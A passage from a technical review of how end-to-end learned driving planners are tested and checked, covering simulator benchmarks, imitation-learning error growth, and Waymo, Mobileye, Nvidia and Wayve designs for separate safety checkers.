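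If a test counts as a failure when a pedestrian named in the text doesn't affect the car's path, engineers would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The tests would have to cover the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Engineers would also have to repeat them after significant changes to the model, because results can differ even between models in the same family. False text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on the older Alpamayo-R1.

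Passing would support claims only about the hazards that the text mentions. When a simulated pedestrian stood in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations mentioned the pedestrian about 76% of the time and ORION's about 25%. A model may still have detected a pedestrian that its explanation omits, since a car can slow down without the text giving the reason. Short explanations therefore cannot replace an object list as evidence that the system detects pedestrians.

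## Simulator tests of complete driving policies

Engineers can test how a network drives even when they can't establish what it detects. For several years, researchers mostly did this with open-loop tests on nuScenes. In 2023, two research groups found that a planner could get a leading score on these tests without camera or lidar input.

### Planners without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network whose only input was the car's own motion, including its speed and past path. Its average path error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used sensors to see the road. The past path may have revealed part of the answer, because a human driver had produced it, so Li, Yu and colleagues left it out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). Their network, Ego-MLP,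 received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a command such as "turn left".

The table compares Ego-MLP with two camera-based planners, each tested with and without data on the car's motion. The last column shows how often proposed paths crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge crossed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
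| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras and motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

The camera-based planners came close to Ego-MLP's path error only when they also had the car's motion. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. VAD showed another case of causal confusion when Li and colleagues altered its inputs. Blank images made its perception fail completely but its planned paths only slightly worse, while a false speed of 100 metres per second produced wildly impractical paths.

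Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure because path error barely penalises a planner for leaving the road. The new measure changes how the planners rank. Camera-only UniAD crosses the road edge less often than Ego-MLP, although its path error is about three times as large.

Path error is also more informative when the recordings are harder. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied driving, and the camera-free network had the largest path error and drove worst in closed loop. But UniAD drove best even though VAD had the smallest path error, so path error still didn't rank the planners reliably.

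### Scoring where the path leads

*NAVSIM* (2024) still uses real recordings, but it changes the scoring and removes scenes that are too easy. Before this filtering, a program that held a constant speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. Afterwards, the program scored 22% and the humans 95%.

The score depends on what would happen if the car followed the proposed path for four seconds:

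$$\text{score}=N\times D\times\frac{5\,T_c+5\,P+2\,C}{12}.$$

$N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and $D$ is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms reward a safe time to collision ($T_c$), progress ($P$) and comfort ($C$). An otherwise faultless path that makes half the possible progress scores 0.79, but one that hits a pedestrian scores 0, however closely it resembles the human driver's. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) lists scores on this benchmark of 65.6 out of 100 for a camera-free network and 83.4 for UniAD.

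In the original NAVSIM, the planner plans only once, and other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classifies it as an open-loop test with simulation-based scoring. A car that cuts in sharply may score well because the vehicle behind it does not brake in response.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage that tests recovery from drift. They rendered new camera views from positions up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path, and gave most weight to views near where the planner's first path would end. Across 83 planners, this score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best one-stage test. But the planners received true object positions and maps instead of images, so the comparison does not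 show that the rendered views are realistic enough.

### How small errors grow

A closed-loop test also exposes errors that build on each other. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound. Suppose a learned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $e$ at each step, in situations the expert encountered, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most $eT^2$.

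Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second gives $T=100$. With $e=0.001$, $eT^2=10$, which equals the cost of ten completely bad steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be $eT=0.1$.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term in the bound with a hypothetical policy that gets lost after its first mistake and stays lost, so every remaining step counts as an error. In this example, the policy has a 9.5% chance of a mistake within 100 steps and spends 4.9 steps lost on average, about half the bound.

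The bound is a worst case. A car that drifts ten centimetres can usually steer back, so the mistake leads to only a few bad steps. Ross and colleagues prove that in such cases the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, provided that $e$ is measured on the situations the learned policy reaches. Their training method, DAgger, collects these situations by letting the policy drive. An expert supplies the correct action for each one, and developers retrain the policy on all the data so far.

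The classical bound may be too optimistic for steering because it treats each action as either right or wrong. A steering angle varies continuously, and a network almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in seemingly harmless systems, unless the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes collecting more exploratory data and having the policy commit to several actions at a time. Committing to several actions could also slow the car's response to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

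### What a driving score rewards

Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short routes in CARLA. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, explain its driving score. For each route, the score starts with the percentage completed and shrinks with every violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. The final score is the average over all routes. A separate success rate gives the share of routes that a planner completes without any violation.

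Under these rules, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route gets 50 points, while one that drives faultlessly but stops permanently after 40% of the route gets 40. The driving score therefore measures useful driving and only partly accounts for safety, so a safety case could not rely on it alone.

Wang and colleagues compared published results for the same planners on both kinds of test. Among seven planners, UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM's score matched the driving score much better, ranking eight planners in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90). But its progress component correlated with the driving score much more strongly (0.83) than its collision component did (0.45), and the planner with the best collision component ranked fifth on driving score. These correlations are rough because they cover only eight planners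 and scores can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model.

### Safe2Drive

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners with high Bench2Drive scores could handle common hazards. It added 100 scenarios with work zones, jaywalkers, and pedestrians or workers hidden behind vehicles and buildings. It tested SimLingo, which uses only cameras, and LEAD, an imitation-learning planner that also uses lidar and radar.

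| Scenarios | Routes | LEAD driving score | LEAD routes with a collision | SimLingo driving score | SimLingo routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All Safe2Drive | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |
| Bench2Drive, for comparison | 220 | 94.70 | not listed | 85.07 | not listed |

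LEAD's success rate fell from 82.1% to 37.0%, and SimLingo's from 67.3% to 48.0%. The simulated towns were part of the training set, so unfamiliar streets don't explain the drop. Both planners had difficulty in work zones when barrels redefined the lanes. Work zones have also troubled driverless cars on real roads.

In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible to LEAD's cameras for 1.2 seconds before the impact. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo had only 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 36 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs 6.2 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared, even if it reacts instantly. Braking could have made SimLingo's impact less severe, but the car would have had to approach more slowly to avoid it reliably.

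Sahu and colleagues also propose a SafeDriving Score, which adds penalties for touching work-zone objects, failing to slow down before a collision and straying within the lane. It then multiplies the result by the share of short driving segments that were smooth. LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. These low scores mostly reflect jerky driving. The added penalties reduce LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88, and the smoothness factor of 0.321 accounts for the rest of the drop.

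The fall from the Bench2Drive scores also has two possible causes, because the routes differ. The new scenarios may be harder for any driver, or the planners may have learned habits that work only in familiar scenarios. An expert driver's score on the same routes would help separate the two causes, but Safe2Drive does not report one.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares planners' performance on 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a single unfamiliar change. The success rates of seven learned planners were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all were solvable.

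Some failures had little to do with perception. The planner PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, yet its score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane.

When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its text often mentioned a nonexistent car or cyclist to follow. Planners did much better when they only had to slow down for something that looked different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian; in those cases, the combined score of the four strongest fell by 7.2% on average.

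Unlike a search that flags whole scenes, a matched pair can link a failure to one triggering condition, such as missing cones.

### Between the tested conditions

A planner that passes on a clear day and in thick fog may still fail in thin fog, because its errors do not necessarily increase with the strength of a disturbance. For instance, it might follow lane markings by day and a kerb lit by headlights at night, but detect neither reliably at dusk.

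Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculate limits on a network's errors across the whole range. They trained small networks to steer a car at 32 km/h on two CARLA roads, a highway and an arterial road. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and another also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The researchers rendered each view along the road with and without a disturbance, then defined the strengths between as blends of the two images:

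$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{disturbed}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le1.$$

Bound propagation takes a range of $s$ and calculates limits on the network's internal values, layer by layer. The result is a range that contains every steering command the network could give for those values of $s$. This output range can be wider than necessary, but dividing the range of $s$ into 16 parts makes it tighter.

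The researchers then compare the average steering error along the road with a safe limit. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. They assume an error lasts 1.85 seconds, and a constant error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that space in that time. They chose the duration from highway test drives, so the calculation's agreement with every highway drive is weaker evidence than it seems.

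The arterial road is a better test. In low sun, the average error of the network trained only in clear conditions was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at 60% strength. In fog, it was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at 41% strength. The network would have passed a check that used only full-strength images in both conditions, yet the car left its lane on every lap.

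This doesn't confirm that the intermediate strengths were to blame, because the failed laps used full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated error was within the limit. The averaging may therefore miss dangerous errors, perhaps because a mistake in one bend cancels a mistake in another. Nobody has yet run laps at the intermediate strengths.

The method can also be too strict. The network trained in all four conditions kept its lane on the arterial road in fog and at night, but the method did not certify it for either condition. The calculation lets the disturbance change independently at each of 133 points, so every error can push the car the same way, which real fog would be very unlikely to do.

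Even a certificate would cover only lane keeping on these two simulated roads, with one camera and a network that only steers. It would not cover braking for a pedestrian, for example. The method also needs the network's weights, so it cannot be used on a supplier's closed model.

### Rare failures behind a good average

The planner DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, but Sural and Rajkumar found that it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes. A zero means the planned path hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or goes the wrong way.

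The DriveSafer system adds training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly. While driving, it generates variants of the planner's preferred path with small changes in direction, speed and sideways position, and also considers the planner's second and third choices. A rule-based check then compares all of these paths with a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and selects the safest.

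The number of zero scores, which indicate severe failures, fell by almost half to 340, while the average score rose only 2.2 points to 90.3. Scenes with a score above zero averaged about 93 for both systems, so nearly all the improvement came from having fewer zeros. The average alone would not show how much severe failures had declined.

Most of the gain came from fewer off-road failures, which fell from 448 to 154. The collision component barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. DriveSafer checks its paths against a map, and the benchmark scores paths the same way, so the result partly shows that a planner scores better when it can apply the benchmark's own rule. Sural and Rajkumar also assume that the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane. They haven't yet tested the system in a closed loop, where avoiding one hazard could lead the car into another.

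### From the simulator to the road

Realistic-looking images do not guarantee a realistic test. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard mathematical model of fog, which reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but their network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's own fog. CARLA's fog could also differ from real fog in ways that affect the network but that people would not notice in the images.

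Newer simulators reconstruct scenes from real photographs, which should narrow the visual gap between simulation and real driving. But reconstruction can leave out conditions that engineers need to test. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses one of these simulators, HUGSIM. Cao and colleagues removed scenes with water droplets or flare on the lens because these interfered with the reconstruction. In their test, surrounding vehicles react to the car being tested, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever it does.

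Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step but not enough for real roads. This argument is reasonable for planners trained in CARLA, such as LEAD and SimLingo, because they failed in the simulator they were trained in. It is less convincing for a planner trained on real images, which may fail in CARLA only because the graphics differ from its training data. Neither kind of failure shows how often a commercial robotaxi would fail. Guan and colleagues recommend testing planners on real recordings as well as in a reactive simulator, since the two methods have different weaknesses.

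Simulators are best at finding triggering conditions that depend on where things are and how they move, such as a child behind a bus, a blocked lane or a construction site without its usual cones. They are less reliable for conditions that depend on how a real sensor responds, such as glare on a wet lens, or on subtle human behaviour, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb. Automated searches can find dangerous combinations that nobody planned, but they can only combine objects and behaviours already in the simulator.

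Engineers can use a parked van and a pedestrian dummy on a closed track to check many of the failures a simulator finds. Simulator passes are harder to confirm, because a few successful track runs cannot rule out a rare failure.

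## Company documents: Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia on separate checks of a learned planner

No practical amount of testing can rule out rare failures, so developers of driverless cars also prepare for the planner to be wrong. Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia all describe designs in which a learned network proposes a path and another component decides whether the car follows it. If engineers could show that this checker stops nearly every dangerous path, it would matter less that they can't explain why the network proposed one.

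### Waymo: an AI system that checks another

Waymo explained its current approach in August 2026. The company once used many specialised programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green, but they became unmaintainable as their number grew. It now prefers a few large models, which can learn from the data which details matter. It does not put everything into one network, because people would struggle to understand how that network made decisions. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

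Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Unlike a fixed rule such as a limit on braking force, a learned judgement about risk can be wrong for the same reasons as a learned plan, so the fourteen safety concerns apply to the checker too. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) recommends a deterministic, transparent supervisor because engineers can assure it more easily.

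Fixed rules have their own limits. In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lanes beside it are clear. Waymo's VLM can prompt the planner to turn around or take another route. If the planner ignored the prompt, a checker that checked only geometry would still allow the car to drive past the fire.

It is less clear how separate the layer is. In December 2025, Waymo said that the decoder that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating paths, and that the objects and road features its model outputs make safety checks possible while the car is driving. The checker therefore seems to rely at least partly on the planner's own perception of the scene. Waymo does not say in either account whether the checker also has its own perception.

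The same question arises for Waymo's Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving in recordings from the road and from closed-loop simulation. Waymo argues that without a strong critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic by adapting the same foundation model. If that model had never learned to recognise an unusual kind of wheelchair, the car might pass one too closely and the Critic might not flag it. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, which could expose some of these shared blind spots.

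Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. The August statement gives no results from that comparison, and no figures for how often the checking layer blocks a path or misses a bad one. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's long head start. Waymo (2026) reports a 93% reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians, but this figure covers the whole system and can't show how much the checker contributed.

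Figures on the checker would belong in Waymo's safety case. Waymo (2025) published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a new release is ready, but not the full safety argument and its evidence. In 2023, a Waymo spokesperson told The Verge that companies typically share actual safety cases with regulators because the documents often contain sensitive information, according to a copy of the article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. At that point, Waymo had released a framework for building a safety case.

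Waymo (2024) announced a review of its programme for emergency responders by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) announced a TÜV SÜD audit of its methods and processes, including how it demonstrates that the car is safe and how it manages remote assistance. Such an audit can confirm that Waymo has a sound procedure for collecting evidence, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous paths the checker catches.

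### Mobileye's case against one network

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, argues against relying on a single end-to-end network. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, make this case in a series of posts and slides, often contrasting Mobileye's approach with Tesla's. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the alternative.

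Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that most drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping. A network that predicts what people do will learn the common behaviour instead of the correct one. Developers can remove rolling stops from the recordings, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply in *Autonomous decisions* (2024) that this only moves hand-written code from the car to the data preparation, where bugs may be harder to find. The objection is strongest against pure imitation, because reinforcement learning can penalise a rolling stop however common it is.

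They also argue that one network may make poor use of several sensors. Suppose camera, radar and lidar systems each err independently in one case in 1,000. If developers train the three separately and let them vote, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. In the slides' mathematical example, a single network trained on all the inputs stays at one error in 1,000 for about a thousand times as long as learning the camera alone would take. This is probably because radar and lidar are easier to learn from in the example, and once the network relies on them, it makes too few mistakes to learn much from the camera. The example is highly simplified, and developers could reduce the problem by first training the network to perceive with each sensor.

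Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that an end-to-end network can have an extra branch that detects objects. They say this helps because rare farm vehicles appear at the roadside far more often than directly ahead, and learning to detect them there prepares the network for the more dangerous case of one directly ahead. Their criticism therefore applies much more to a network that learns only from driving actions than to a jointly trained modular system.

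Their third objection is that rare situations are too numerous to fix one at a time. Mobileye's target is one critical failure in 10 million hours of driving. If a million cars each drove an hour a day and failed once in a million hours, the fleet would have one failure a day. If 1,000 equally rare situations caused all the failures, developers would have to fix 900 of those situations to reach the target. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years, even if every fix worked and caused no new problems.

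Under Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's own assumptions, it would take longer, an expected 2,300 days or so (6.3 years), because the remaining failures turn up less often as developers fix the others. With ten times as many cars, it would take under eight months. They acknowledge that nobody knows the real distribution of rare situations, so the example shows only that waiting for failures could be slow.

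Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, calculate that if error falls with the tenth root of the amount of data, cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes $10^{40}$ times as much data. They take the exponent from studies of language models, which measure average prediction error rather than crash rates, so the figure is a poor forecast for cars. In a companion piece, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they analyse a small network and find that a case ten times rarer needs about a hundred times as much training. They add that the result doesn't mean end-to-end learning cannot work.

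Mobileye's systems also have rare failures. The company uses an AI agent called Meteor to name types of failure and collect more examples of each. In one demonstration, Meteor suggested that a model recognised people poorly when their legs or heads were hidden, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian behind a parked car. This weakness is in perception, which a modular stack also needs.

### Two views of the road

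Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production design combines the two systems. Mobileye treats the chance that the finished car misses a critical object as the product of their miss rates.

Voting works for a yes/no question such as whether to brake, but three systems may give three different answers about where the lane runs. For these cases Mobileye proposes a *Primary-Guardian-Fallback* design. The primary system gives an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies a replacement if it isn't. The car gets a wrong answer only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of a wrong answer is about $3\varepsilon^2$, the same as for a majority vote.

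Werling and colleagues compare this design with a similar one already in use, BMW's Level 3 system, which switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more safety constraints. BMW calculates each constraint from a different sensor channel, so its checker does not depend on one shared description of the scene.

Mobileye and Waymo disagree about generative AI. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a VLM that advises the planner about complex scenes but never outputs a path. A faster system handles safety, which keeps generative models out of the safety loop. Mobileye says the slower decisions "don't affect safety", but this is doubtful for decisions such as obeying a police officer's hand signals.

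### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye treats planning mistakes differently from perception mistakes because people can agree on whether there is a car ahead, but not always on whether the automated car should have yielded to it. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) therefore sets two requirements. The system must fail no more often than human drivers, and its maker must eliminate unreasonable risk and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

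Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced, draws that line with formulas. For following another vehicle, it assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes at a gentler rate. The minimum safe gap is

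$$d=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}.$$

Here $v$ is the following car's speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ its acceleration during that time and $b_{\text{own}}$ its braking rate. The lead car has speed $v_{\text{lead}}$ and braking rate $b_{\text{lead}}$. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The following car covers 10.4 metres before braking, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore $10.4+57.8-25\approx43$ metres.

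The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the following car also brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 14 metres. If it takes a full second to respond, as it might with a slow reasoning model, the gap grows to 63 metres. RSS makes these assumptions explicit, so a regulator can debate them and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Mobileye aims for a planner that never causes a crash, and says that RSS guarantees this. The guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If the lead car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the following car needs about 68 metres, not 43. The formula also needs accurate measurements. If the checker overestimates the gap by 8 metres, it will measure a true gap of 36 metres as 44 and accept it. If perception misses the lead car, the checker cannot calculate the gap.

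RSS also can't determine on its own how cautious a car should be where its view is blocked. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked vehicles, where a child on a fast electric bike might suddenly appear. A car prepared for every such case would move so slowly that it blocked traffic. Somebody has to decide how fast a hidden road user might reasonably emerge before the formulas can be used to calculate the car's speed.

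### Nvidia: two planners and a chooser

Nvidia says it puts two driving systems in one car, a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" and an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo for complex and unusual situations. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry event in September 2026, gives the clearest account of how the car chooses between them. According to its coverage of a talk by Nvidia's Matt Cragun, each stack generates a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one.

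Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. This evaluator may be the arbitration layer. Nvidia seems to reason that Alpamayo can interpret scenes the classical stack was not designed for, while the classical stack's planner is easier to certify. These accounts describe the design but give no evidence of how often the arbitration layer chooses the safer path.

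Choosing between paths can require more understanding of the scene than rejecting a path that would cause a collision. If a traffic light is green but a police officer signals "stop", the classical stack might propose driving on while Alpamayo proposes stopping, and neither path would hit anyone. To choose correctly, the arbitration layer must interpret the officer's signal. If it relies on Alpamayo for this, it isn't an independent check on Alpamayo's path.

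Always choosing the more cautious path would solve this case but leave the car stuck in others. When Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on an empty simulated road, a layer with this rule would have kept it there even if a classical stack had detected that the road was clear.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) tested a related design that arbitrates between several driving systems. In simulated tests of late object detection, using two systems improved safety and gave the car more chances to go around a hazard instead of stopping. But the design depends on a capable fallback. If every option is dangerous, its arbitration logic does not search for the least dangerous one.

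Test results for Alpamayo may not apply to the version in the car either. Cragun said Nvidia would compress the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for use in vehicles, so engineers would need to test the smaller model together with the arbitration layer.

### What a second system is worth

All three companies rely on the idea that two systems rarely fail together. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path in a share $p$ of situations, and the checker ordinarily misses a share $m$ of these paths. In a share $c$ of the planner's failures, the same cause also blinds the checker. The dangerous path then reaches the wheels with probability

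$$P=p\,[c+(1-c)\,m].$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, $m$ is 1 in 100 and the failures are fully independent ($c=0$), the rate is one failure in a million. If a tenth of the planner's failures have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, the rate is 10.9 in a million, about eleven times higher. Making the checker ten times better at catching the other failures would lower that only to about 10.1 in a million. Even if only 1% of planner failures had such a shared cause, the rate would be about double the original.

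Independence also reduces the testing needed, as in the example of braking with three sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that two independent sensing systems could meet a target of one failure in 10 million hours if each failed once in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day without a failure could demonstrate the 10,000-hour rate at 95% confidence in about three days, but would need about eight years to demonstrate the 10-million-hour rate directly.

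Different sensors arguably fail in different ways. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote in 2017 that bad weather may make a camera miss real objects and make lidar report objects that are not there. But sensors can also fail together, as when a parked van blocks all of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists sensors that have difficulty in similar situations among the causes that can defeat a monitor.

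Developers can measure the overlap by collecting cases in which the planner proposed a dangerous path and counting how many the checker missed. If the planner fails once in 10,000 situations, collecting 1,000 failures would take about 10 million situations. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, so it should be able to estimate the overlap. The estimate would be too low if the simulator did not reproduce the fog, glare or unfamiliar objects that confuse both systems on real roads.

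### A rule-based guard in simulation

The best recent public measurements of a checker on an end-to-end planner come from university researchers in Colombia and Saudi Arabia. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues added five fixed rules to TransFuser v6, an imitation-learning planner, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with the closest command the rules allow, and engineers can trace the change to a particular rule.

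The obstacle rule uses a simplified version of the RSS distance that leaves out acceleration during the response time. As a result, with the numbers from the following-distance example, it would require 35 metres instead of 43.

The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive's pairs of familiar and changed routes. The table gives percentages of routes, except for the driving score, which is out of 100.

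| Measure | Planner alone | Planner with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, changed routes | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score, changed routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate, familiar routes | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3 | 92.0 |

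This is good evidence that simple rules can prevent crashes that a strong learned planner would cause. However, the researchers ran only the guarded version themselves and took the scores for the planner alone from a public leaderboard, so differences between runs could account for some of the change.

The guard also performed far worse than the checker in the calculation, which missed only one failure in 100. Nearly half of the pedestrian collisions still occurred with the guard. Some may have been unavoidable by the time it could act, but its inputs also limited it. It uses the planner's own detected objects, map and intended path, so an error in these can affect both. Radar gives the guard partly independent information. In one scene, the planner mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard stopped the car because radar detected something solid.

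The same dependence limits which networks the guard can protect. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say that engineers can add the necessary outputs to a network. But an added output would come from the same internal values as the path, so it might omit the same pedestrian. A separate perception system would be a better source for the checker, although it would bring back much of the modular stack that end-to-end driving was meant to replace.

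Checks also reduce mobility. *SafetyNet* (2021), an earlier system that could replace a learned planner's path with a fallback, reduced simulated collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The newer guard can only brake or limit steering. When TransFuser v6 drove into the oncoming lane in one test, the guard stopped the car there, and the benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision. On a real road, the car would have been stopped in the path of oncoming traffic. To return the car to its lane, the guard would need its own planner, and engineers would have to show that this planner was safe too.

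## Company documents: Wayve and Tesla on learned driving with and without a supervising driver

A person at the wheel can do things a simple guard cannot, such as steer a car back out of the oncoming lane. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, and Tesla, which builds its own cars, both rely on a human supervisor for most of their driving but plan to remove that supervisor. Neither appears to have published a full safety case for doing so, and their arguments are scattered across interviews, talks and press statements.

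### Wayve's learned driver

Wayve's central claim is that one network, trained end to end, can drive more safely than hand-written rules. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve chief executive Alex Kendall says the system must be "safe by design". He doesn't expect more data alone to remove hallucinations. He wants an architecture that is still fully learned but supports a "robust behavioral safety case", which would presumably argue from how the car drives rather than from what each part outputs. Such a case suits a network with few readable outputs, but supporting it takes far more driving, as the example of braking with three sensors showed.

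The main reason Wayve gives is that rules fail in unusual situations. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something unexpected happens, whereas human drivers become more cautious (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Learned planners can also be brittle. One in Fail2Drive failed at construction sites without cones.

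As evidence, Kendall says that Wayve's cars drove in more than 500 cities in a year, with nearly the same measures of safety and comfort in every country. He gives no values, and an incident rate could be the same everywhere and still be too high. He acknowledges that the system is weaker on road signs, navigation and local rules. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance.

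Kendall also describes a car edging forward at a turn with a blocked view until it could see, and cars slowing down in London fog. He attributes this behavior to training with world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. The parked van calls for the same kind of caution. A demonstration ride shows that the car can behave this way, but not how reliably it does. Repeated runs past different parked vehicles would test that better.

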